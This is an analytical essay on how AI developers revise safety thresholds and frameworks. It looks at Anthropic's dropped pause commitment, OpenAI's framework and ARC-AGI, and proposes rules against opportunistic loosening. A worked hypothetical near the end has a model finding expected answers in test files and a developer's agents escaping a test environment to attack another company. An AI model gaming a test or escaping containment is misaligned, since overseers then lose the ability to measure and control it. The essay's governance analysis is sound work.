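If someone described a defect before the result was known, they can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse. ARC-AGI-2 also does well on this criterion, because its makers published their criticisms of the first version before o3's score came out. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic's one-line explanation doesn't identify a defect, so readers don't know which defect to look for in its earlier documents.

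Early documentation of a flaw is weaker evidence of principled revision than it seems, because almost every criterion has known flaws. A developer could list ten flaws in its thresholds, leave them unfixed for years, and then fix only the one that would have stopped its next model. A useful check is whether the developer also fixed the flaws that favoured it.

The timing of the complaint also matters. Anthropic wrote on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming difficult and subjective to rule out that a model had reached its lower research threshold, and it removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic put the complaint on record before the revision, but only after the threshold had become a problem for the company.

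### Does the new rule apply to past systems?

People who believe in a new criterion should be willing to apply it to systems they have already judged. o3 was also tested on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored about 3%, so readers could compare its results on both versions of the benchmark. People proposing a new AGI criterion can also check it against humans, as Chen and colleagues did when they declined to require scientific breakthroughs. A definition that nearly all humans fail to meet may have been chosen to exclude machines.

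Anthropic judged Mythos 5 under the new weapons wording but did not report how it would have judged the model under the old wording. It also did not report how it would judge its earlier models under the new wording, although that wording covers less destructive weapons.

Applying a new safety threshold to old models can be expensive, because the developer might have to add safeguards to a model that customers already use. In 2023, Anthropic planned for a similar problem. If it discovered that a released model was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were an emergency. A developer may have a practical reason to exempt its released models from a stricter threshold, but it should state that reason.

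### Who gains?

The people who benefit from a revision depend on the kind of scale and on the direction of the change.

| What changes | Who gains if it becomes stricter | Who gains if it becomes looser |
|---|---|---|
| AGI criterion in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, before April 2026 | Microsoft, which receives payments for longer | OpenAI, which can stop paying sooner |
| AGI criterion in public debate | critics who said AGI was far off; developers who want to avoid regulation | developers raising money; companies selling chips or advice |
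| Benchmark, such as ARC-AGI | its makers, whose test stays relevant | developers who can announce a high score |
| Capability needed to cross a safety threshold | the developer, which can put off safeguards | people exposed to the danger; rivals without the threshold |
| Safeguards required after crossing | people exposed to the danger; rivals without the safeguards | the developer, which saves money and time |

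The definition of AGI usually has interested parties on both sides, so someone has a reason to object whichever way it moves. Safety thresholds are different because the developer writes them and also gains if they take more capability to trigger or require fewer safeguards. Most of the people who would lose from such a change have no part in the decision.

The non-profit behind ARC-AGI gained some continued relevance by releasing a harder test, but it did not avoid any obligation by doing so. Anthropic had more at stake with the weapons threshold. If its model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend its protections to more uses and say publicly that the model could help make novel weapons.

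A criterion can be right even if its author has a stake in the outcome. Aguilera Briones likens a definition written by someone who profits from it to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Either could be technically excellent but would be less suitable as a public standard. The larger the author's stake, the more evidence readers should want that the revision fixed a real defect.

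### Timing as evidence

People become suspicious when a bar moves just before someone reaches it. Suppose we think there's a 30% chance that a certain revision is opportunistic. We also think a revision would come just before a model reaches the threshold 80% of the time if it is opportunistic, and 50% of the time if it is honest. If the revision does come at that point, the probability that it is opportunistic is:

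(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 41%

With these invented numbers, the timing raises the probability of goalpost moving from 30% to 41%. An honest revision is still more likely, so timing alone shouldn't convince anyone. The 41% figure depends heavily on how often honest revisions have the same timing.

| Chance of such timing if the revision is honest | Chance that the revision is opportunistic |
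|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 30% |

In the last row, honest and opportunistic revisions are equally likely to have this timing, so it doesn't help us tell them apart. A company that assesses an important model every few weeks is in roughly this situation.

We should also expect honest revisions when models get close to a threshold, because its flaws are easiest to see then. A vague threshold causes no trouble while every model is far below it. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Testing a chatbot from 2020 would not have revealed how wide this gap was. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available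 by the time they finish.

In 2023, Anthropic planned for the possibility that a model would trigger a test before the safeguards were ready. The company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, Anthropic would write a new test and update its policy before resuming training. The timing of such a revision would always have been suspicious, but Anthropic would have had to pause training before arguing for the change, and the argument would have had to go through the board.

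Other evidence can outweigh the timing. Suppose someone had documented the defect a year earlier, and we think such a record is three times as likely if the revision is honest as if it is opportunistic. If this evidence is independent of the timing, the probability of opportunism falls from 41% to about 19%.

### The commitment to pause

The most heated dispute about a revised safety framework is over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company dropped its commitment to pause. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet follow the required safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

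Anthropic allowed itself exceptions from the start, but they grew broader. The table combines the 2023 text with GovAI's accounts of the later versions.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic could proceed without the usual safeguards | an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards | no general commitment to pause, so no exception needed |
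| What it would have to do | consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible | acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, with approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it relies on how little risk it adds |

In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic also said that it would not count rivals' language models as part of the existing level of risk, because doing so could lead to a race to the bottom. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

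### The case for dropping it

Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic acknowledges that its old policy required it to keep its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did, and that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

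Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless rival would create a 10% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic paused. If Anthropic carries on, its safety research and example reduce the rival's risk to 8%, but its own models add 1 percentage point. The total is then about 9%, so carrying on is safer. If Anthropic's influence only reduces the rival's risk to 9.5%, the total is about 10.5% and pausing is safer. The argument therefore holds only if Anthropic has a fairly large effect on its rivals, and it is weaker if competition from Anthropic also makes them hurry.

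Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, adds that some of the safeguards were out of reach. He says Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state attackers at that point. He thinks providing it would have taken a pause, possibly of several years. For the strongest attackers, Anthropic cites a RAND report that found adequate security "currently not possible".

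Karnofsky also argues that the pause commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work, people would be under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. He expects it to be easier to write honestly about risk when the consequences of crossing a threshold are smaller.

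This is a real problem, but it applies to any threshold with a burdensome consequence. A company could remove the pressure completely by attaching no consequences to its thresholds, but then its honest assessments would not stop it from doing anything dangerous. Karnofsky answers that public goals, embarrassment and annoyed managers still give people strong reasons to build safeguards. He admits he can't be confident this will work.

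The last part of the defence is that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy. Anthropic did write in the first version that the policy would evolve, and it set out a process for changing it. But it also wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level or slightly modifying a test. Dropping the commitment to pause was within its rights, but it was a much larger change than Anthropic had told readers to expect.

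### The case against

Many critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. In March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

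According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, employees gave the same impression. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later.

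Outsiders can't check what employees said in private, but one of them, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, largely concedes the point. He wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He thinks this showed poor judgement and counts himself among those responsible.

It is harder to establish how much people relied on the commitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, said Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that it had played some role in recruitment, but said the voluntary commitments were meant to make similar regulation more likely by showing that they worked. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen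 of who promised what and who made important plans because of it.

The dates support the critics on one point. For about a year, people outside the company were relying on a commitment that some people inside it were working to remove. Thomas says that many employees could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Anthropic published the "public commitment" wording again in March, when the old policy was still in force because the board had not yet approved a change.

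thezvi also rejects the idea that the commitment had always depended on other companies. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could relax its safeguards after a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Under version 3.0, it may be willing to cross first. He does credit Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, which he thinks is much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

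Karnofsky and thezvi disagree on the more basic question of whether loosening a commitment should count against a company at all. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a rule is bad. thezvi replies that anger over broken commitments was what enforced them. Karnofsky's own account of how these policies work partly supports this reply, because he expected companies to build safeguards partly to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. If companies could lower their targets without embarrassment, they would have less reason to meet them.

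### Qualified approval from GovAI

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but came to see it more favourably. They considered three things Anthropic could have done:

- keep the commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind
- keep it but use the exception, which would encourage the company to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot
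- drop it openly, explain why, and add other measures

They prefer the last of these because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

Their objection to the second option also partly applies to the third. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that it adds little risk, though the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic could also have kept the old commitment and published the new policy as its plan for when it used the exception. Karnofsky thought this might have been reasonable but worried that two incompatible plans would confuse the people building the safeguards.

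Williams and Freund have several reservations. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. They also think Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem. They were less worried about losing the commitment than some others were, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

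### Trying the four tests on version 3.0

Whether Anthropic would have dropped the commitment anyway depends on which of its reasons mattered most, and the published reasons don't settle that. The worry about distorted judgement would apply whatever the next model could do. But the worry about unreachable safeguards became urgent because Anthropic expected to need them soon, and it said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Anthropic might well have kept its commitment if security against state attackers had turned out to be easy to achieve, or if every rival had promised to pause too.

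METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped develop in 2023, already discussed the danger that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the problem in 2026 as an excuse. But the company's earlier statements look worse, because they described the commitment as unilateral when people close to the policy already knew why a unilateral pause might be a mistake.

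Applying version 3.0 to past models reveals very little. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on whether that would happen. By April 2026 the market put the chance at about 0%. If the old commitment never stopped a model, past releases get the same results with or without it. The difference would appear only with a future model whose safeguards weren't ready.

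Anthropic clearly gains from the change, since it avoids a pause that could have been ruinous. The new work it took on, including a Risk Report every three to six months, is a much smaller burden than pausing. The public also gains if Anthropic is right about what would happen after a unilateral pause, but bears most of the harm if it is wrong. Anthropic's stake is a reason to examine the collective-action argument carefully, but it isn't evidence of whether the argument is correct.

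The four tests assess whether the old rule was defective, so they can't show whether Anthropic broke a promise. A person can have an excellent reason to abandon a promise that others were counting on. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise. thezvi agrees, and says that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it had said it would.

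## Rules that make opportunistic revision harder

Outsiders usually have to judge a revision from whatever records the developer kept. A developer could make revisions easier to judge by adopting rules for them before anyone knows which model a change would help. Some rules keep old and new verdicts comparable, some limit when a developer can loosen a threshold, and some specify who has to agree.

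### Dated baselines and version numbers

A dated baseline keeps the comparison point fixed as AI improves. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the AI models available in 2023. Dated baselines become harder to test against over time because testers have to recreate conditions that no longer exist. To run OpenAI's comparison in 2030, they would need novices who were willing to work without a chatbot and hadn't already learned the subject from one.

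A developer can get around the rule by choosing a year of unusually fast progress as the baseline, which makes a later doubling less likely. A baseline averaged over several years is harder to exploit.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared safety standards that would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits could be adjusted as trust in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. Because the limit is relative to human abilities, it could rise along with the systems it is meant to restrain if people become more capable by working with AI.

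Separate version numbers for the criterion and the test would show which of the two had changed. Anthropic's policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, and in 2024 its staff replaced them with tasks they thought better measured the same ability. Anthropic later acknowledged that one could read the policy as requiring an update first. With separate numbers, it could have published a second version of the test under the first version of the criterion, and the board would not have had to approve every new test.

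Version numbers are easy to add, but a developer can avoid issuing a new version by moving everything important into the test. A criterion of "substantial acceleration, as measured by our current tests" could stay at version 1 forever while the tests changed what counted as substantial. One safeguard is to have an outsider check any new test that reverses a verdict on whether a model meets the criterion.

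Outsiders also need to be able to run the test. OpenAI has proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so others can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at reasoning without getting closer to a limit based on perplexity alone.

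Keeping the old wording next to the result helps too. Anthropic does this for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the "current" participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards from April to September. Readers can compare the two texts and see that "current" came to mean a period after Anthropic set the goal. They can also ask whether the result covers chemical weapons.

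### Double scoring, and how statisticians do it

Double scoring shows how much of a change in results comes from a new test or wording. Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they change how they measure unemployment or prices, so they often measure one period both ways and use the ratio of the results to rescale the older figures. If unemployment in that period is 8% by the old definition and 7.2% by the new one, they multiply the older figures by 0.9 to get a continuous series.

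Converting old AI test scores to a new test with a single ratio can give badly wrong results. METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, a ratio of about 1.55. Applying that ratio to Opus 4.5's old score of 289 minutes predicts 448 minutes, but Opus 4.5 scored 320 on the new tasks. Testers therefore need to rerun old models on the new test.

Running an old and a new measure side by side can mislead, even when done carefully. In January 1994 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new questionnaire for its monthly household survey, after trying it for 18 months on a separate sample of about 12,000 households. The trial suggested that the new questionnaire would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. The Bureau then gave the old questionnaire to the separate sample, and its economists Anne Polivka and Stephen Miller later concluded that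 the new one had almost no effect on the overall rate. Most of the gap had come from other differences between the two surveys. AI testers have an advantage because they can give the same model both tests.

Linking old and new figures doesn't stop a government from choosing a convenient definition. Critics counted about thirty changes to how Britain measured official unemployment between 1979 and the mid-1990s, and nearly all of them lowered the figure. Statisticians recalculated earlier figures using the latest definition, which made the trend easier to follow but also lowered the past figures. A reader who cared about the level still needed the old definition. A safety threshold depends on the level, so a consistent trend isn't enough to show whether a system has crossed it.

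The American approach to revising price statistics suits thresholds better. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics improves its methods, it doesn't revise past values of its main consumer price index, because pensions and contracts depend on the published figures. It also publishes a research series that applies current methods to past decades. An AI developer could similarly keep using the old score to decide what it has to do about existing models, and use the new one to describe progress.

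A developer that scores models under both the old and new wording of a threshold can still mislead people by choosing which models to score. It might pick an old model so far below the threshold that it gets the same verdict under either wording. The rule should therefore name the models in advance, and include both the latest release and any model under assessment.

### Freezing the rules during an assessment

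Under a freeze, a developer can't loosen a threshold for a model it is already assessing, so it can't change the wording, interpretation or consequence after seeing worrying results. Anthropic's policy has no freeze, and the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026, while it was assessing Astra. According to Constantin, the new monitoring alone added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want a higher threshold, but on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The post links to the April 2025 announcement of the framework, which suggests that OpenAI applied the old text. With a freeze in place, readers would have known in advance which text applied.

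If a company is always assessing some model, a freeze on rule changes during assessments could become permanent. The freeze works better if it applies to each model separately, so that new wording covers only models whose assessment hasn't begun. The company could still change the rules shortly before it formally opens an assessment, when early results have already given it a good idea of the outcome. Starting each model's freeze when its training begins would make this harder.

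### What happened in clinical trials

Medical research has long had a similar rule. A trial's *primary outcome* is the result it is mainly designed to measure, such as deaths within a year. Researchers who measure twenty outcomes and choose the main one afterwards can easily find one that makes the treatment look good by chance. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have therefore required researchers to publicly register a trial and its outcomes before the first patient joins. Researchers can change an outcome later, but under reporting guidelines they should disclose the change and explain why.

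Many registered clinical trials still switch outcomes without saying so. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that 31% of 147 adequately registered trials had a published primary outcome that differed from the registered one. They could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

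The COMPare project checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in 2015. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues reported the results in *COMPare* (2019):

- 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter.
- On average, trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones.
- Trials added an average of 5.4 outcomes without declaring that these were new.
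- The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

Registration didn't prevent switching, but it let a small team of outsiders detect it. The journals often didn't enforce their own rules, even when someone sent them a list of errors. Some editors objected that not every discrepancy was misconduct, because registry entries can be incomplete or out of date. That is true, but it is also a reason to keep the entries up to date.

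Some evidence suggests that registration changes results as well as records. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when registration had become usual. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary treatment also improved over those years and left less room for new drugs to help.

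AI developers have weaker incentives to follow such a rule. A journal can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, and researchers need journals. No comparable gatekeeper can refuse a model because its developer changed the threshold halfway through testing.

### Waiting before a looser rule takes effect

A delay gives outsiders time to object to a looser criterion or consequence before it takes effect. If Anthropic had been required to wait 30 days after publishing a looser rule, its May 2025 exclusion of many insiders from the ASL-3 security standard would have taken effect on 13 June, three weeks after the release of Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the March standard or postpone the release. The novel-weapons wording of 26 May 2026 would have taken effect on 25 June, so Anthropic would have judged Mythos 5 under the old wording on 9 June.

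A delay before a revised threshold takes effect keeps a mistaken threshold in force for longer. It also does little to stop a company that plans ahead, because developers know their release schedules months in advance and can publish a looser rule before outsiders have heard of the model that requires it. A ninety-day delay would be harder to plan around than a thirty-day one, but it would also make honest corrections slower.

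### Who has to agree to a looser rule

Managers under commercial pressure find it harder to rewrite a criterion or its consequence when loosening requires more approval than tightening. Anthropic uses the same approval process whether a change loosens or tightens its policy. Its board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust can't veto a change.

The Trust has stronger powers elsewhere in the policy, including a vote on any Risk Report that relies heavily on how little risk Anthropic adds. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. Letting it veto a looser threshold would be a fairly small extension of these powers.

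The value of a veto depends on the Trust's independence. Its trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that they can also appoint a majority of the company's board. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for a share sale as showing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, a veto would be useful against investors but much less so against founders who wanted to proceed.

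Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, proposed changes to the framework go through the same internal process as decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that decisions about models "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it doesn't specify who can change the framework itself. Google DeepMind no longer names the councils that oversee its decisions, so readers can't tell who would approve a looser threshold there.

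A developer can avoid stricter approval by calling a change neutral or mixing it with improvements. An approval rule could treat mixed changes as weakenings, as Zhu does. Reinterpreting a threshold is harder to catch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which could loosen a threshold without a board vote. Publishing these decisions, with dates and numbers, would at least let readers compare them.

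An outside procedural review could check whether the company followed such rules. Anthropic already commissions one about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The reviewers would not need to understand bioweapons to check that 90 days had passed or that the Trust had voted.

### Scheduled reviews

Scheduled reviews mainly guard against thresholds that stay the same while the world changes. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) relays the criticism that safety frameworks lack clear mechanisms for regular updates. California now requires large developers to review theirs every year. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to reconsidering all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. In the same revision, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in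 advance, because it thought capabilities did not fall naturally into such levels.

A schedule also makes it easier to detect opportunism from the timing of a revision. If a company normally revises its thresholds each January, an honest revision is unlikely to come just before a June release, so a revision then would be fairly strong evidence of opportunism. Without a schedule, the same timing might be very weak evidence.

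Reviews take time, and frequent ones can produce worse work, as Anthropic found when it tested every three months. A developer can also hold a review that changes nothing, or save changes that loosen its rules for the scheduled date. It should therefore publish the outcome of each review, including the problems it considered and decided not to fix.

### Approval by an outside body

An outside body could stop a developer from loosening a criterion, switching tests or reinterpreting a word for its own benefit. Pistillo proposes a similar arrangement for tests, in which standards organisations would agree on a list of *precursory capabilities*, the simpler abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and developers would adopt it by reference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start with a provisional version. No company could then redefine the measures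 alone, although companies could still lobby the organisation that wrote them.

Nobody currently has this role for the large developers' frameworks. The EU's AI Office receives updates, but the code of practice doesn't require it to approve them. Anthropic says the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. It also says there are no well-established organisations for publicly reviewing Risk Reports. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show demand.

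An outside body may be slow, and it will probably know less than the developer. It may also depend on the developer for money or access. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers partly address this dependence. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for income. The developer could still evade outside review by withholding information or withdrawing from a voluntary arrangement.

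### Do these rules preserve bad thresholds?

The main objection is that rigid rules keep bad thresholds in place and give developers a reason to write vague ones. Anthropic has repeatedly made the first point. After a year with its first policy, it concluded that it needed more flexibility, and it now calls specific lists of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid". GovAI also doesn't expect current frameworks to remain fit for purpose, and doesn't want the industry to settle on one approach too early.

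The objection applies to some rules much more than to others.

| Rule | How it could preserve a bad threshold | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Dated baseline | the old comparison may stop being useful | report against a newer baseline as well before dropping the old one |
| Separate version numbers | hardly at all, since testers can replace a bad test without rewriting the criterion | none needed |
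| Double scoring | the cost of rerunning old tests may discourage improvements | limit the overlap to named models and a fixed period |
| Freeze on loosening | a faulty criterion still applies to models under assessment | allow corrections that an outsider confirms |
| Delay | a faulty criterion stays in force for weeks or months | delay only loosening |
| Stricter approval | a cautious approver may refuse a justified change | require written reasons and vote again at the next review |
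| Scheduled review | people may put off urgent repairs until the next date | allow extra reviews, with an explanation |
| Outside body | a slow or badly informed body may block repairs | set a deadline for its decision |

The harm from keeping a bad threshold also depends on what crossing it triggers. Having to write a report because of a mistaken crossing is annoying, but having to stop training for two years could be ruinous. Strict revision rules are therefore easier to justify for thresholds with modest consequences. Thresholds with drastic consequences need a quick way to correct errors, which is a good reason to have an independent evaluator in place before a crisis.

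The second part of the objection is harder to answer, because developers can avoid revision rules by making vague promises, just as they can avoid a duty to list changes. None of the eight rules prevents vagueness, and stricter approval makes it more tempting, because managers can change what a vague threshold means without a vote. The British government has recommended that developers define thresholds through testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Pistillo cites this recommendation in support of more specific frameworks. The recommendation would make sense as a minimum standard alongside the revision rules.

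Another useful rule would require a developer to act as though a model has crossed a threshold if informed observers can't agree whether it has. Courts often treat contracts similarly, interpreting an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The rule would give developers a reason to avoid vague wording. Anthropic's older policies applied a version of this rule to models that the company couldn't show were sufficiently far below a threshold.

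### Levels that nobody owns

Descriptive levels need fewer of these rules. "Levels of AGI" can't stop other people from using "AGI" differently, and it would be bad for science if it could, so a freeze or an approval vote would achieve little.

Dated baselines, version numbers and double scoring still work. Without needing permission, anyone can specify which version of the Levels they mean, say which adults and tools they are comparing a system with, and rate the system under both an old and a new definition. Rival researchers can repeat the ratings, which is a better check on a public definition than a committee would be.

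Benchmarks are in between. An organisation such as ARC Prize controls its own test, so it can number versions, announce replacements early and publish a schedule. It has less need for stricter approval of changes that make the test easier, because an easier benchmark doesn't release anyone from a duty.

Freezes, delays and approval rules need an owner whom others can hold to a promise. Safety frameworks have such owners. A descriptive level can have them too if a contract ties a payment to it. The parties should then fix the version in the contract, agree on who may change it, and publish the standard. OpenAI and Microsoft didn't publish the standard for their expert panel.

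### A threshold with a revision clause

Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. The sketch of one below uses invented numbers, and choosing real ones would require trials.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Concept | AI that can do substantial AI research without human help |
| Criterion, version 1 | working alone, the model matches or beats the median result of skilled researchers given 40 hours, on at least 30 of 60 tasks |
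| Baseline | researchers using only AI tools released before 1 January 2024 |
| Test, version 1.0 | Research Suite 1.0, which an independent evaluator keeps secret, runs and interprets |
| Consequence | the developer stops the model's unsupervised research until it has published a case that the model won't sabotage its work, and an outside reviewer has commented |

The revision clause has six rules:

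1. The evaluator judges each model, and any model derived from it, under the criterion in force when training began, or under a stricter one that the developer has adopted since.
2. A looser criterion or weaker consequence needs the approval of both the board and an independent trust, and takes effect 90 days after the developer publishes it with reasons. A mixed change counts as looser.
3. The evaluator may correct the test at any time. It must check every task for the same fault, including tasks the model failed, and publish scores from before and after the correction.
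4. The chief executive may tighten the criterion immediately. The change lapses after 180 days unless the board confirms it.
5. The board reviews the threshold every January and publishes the result, even if it changes nothing.
6. Any change to this clause counts as loosening.

Suppose a model passes 31 of 60 tasks, one more than the criterion requires. The evaluator then discovers that models could find the expected answers in the files for some tasks. It checks all 60 and finds this fault in six, five of which the model had passed. After the evaluator removes the answers, the model passes only one of the six, so its score falls to 27.

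Rule 3 allows the correction immediately, even though it is very convenient for the developer. The old score partly measured the model's ability to find answers, so keeping it would preserve an obvious mistake. Readers can see both scores, and the evaluator didn't choose which tasks to check based on what would help the developer. The developer might still push for a search for errors only when it dislikes a result, so the evaluator should look for errors before every assessment, whatever the likely score.

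A different model passes 33 tasks, and the developer plans to release it on 10 March. On 3 March the developer proposes to loosen the rule by raising the requirement from 30 tasks to 36, arguing that models scoring in the low thirties still can't plan a research project. The board and the trust agree.

The new criterion takes effect on 1 June, but it won't apply to this model, because training began under the old one. Postponing the release or making a slightly altered copy of the model wouldn't change that. The developer has to stop the model's unsupervised research and write the case, but it can still release the model on 10 March, since the draft doesn't make release depend on the case. If its argument was right, the developer has lost some research time and written a document it didn't need. That seems acceptable in exchange for preventing a company from changing the rule after seeing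 the score.

On 12 July the developer's agents escape from a test environment and attack another company. The chief executive tightens the rule the same day by lowering the number of tasks a model must pass to meet the criterion from 30 to 24. A model already in use had passed 26, so it now meets the criterion, and the developer must stop the model's unsupervised research until the developer has published the case.

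The developer shouldn't have to wait 90 days to tighten a criterion. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet and began monitoring all internal uses of its frontier models that involved tools. Companies need to be able to make such changes quickly and undo any that turn out to be excessive. If every emergency rule were permanent, executives would hesitate to adopt any. Under rule 4, the tightening therefore lapses on 8 January unless the board confirms it. The developer still can't use the lapse to exempt a model from the stricter criterion, because rule 1 applies that criterion to every model whose training began before that date.

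The clause's obvious weakness is that a developer could abandon its whole framework. Rule 6 makes the developer wait 90 days and get the trust's approval first, but these requirements are also the developer's own promises. They would be harder to break if the clause were in a framework that California's law covers. For Anthropic, that may mean its separate compliance document rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy.
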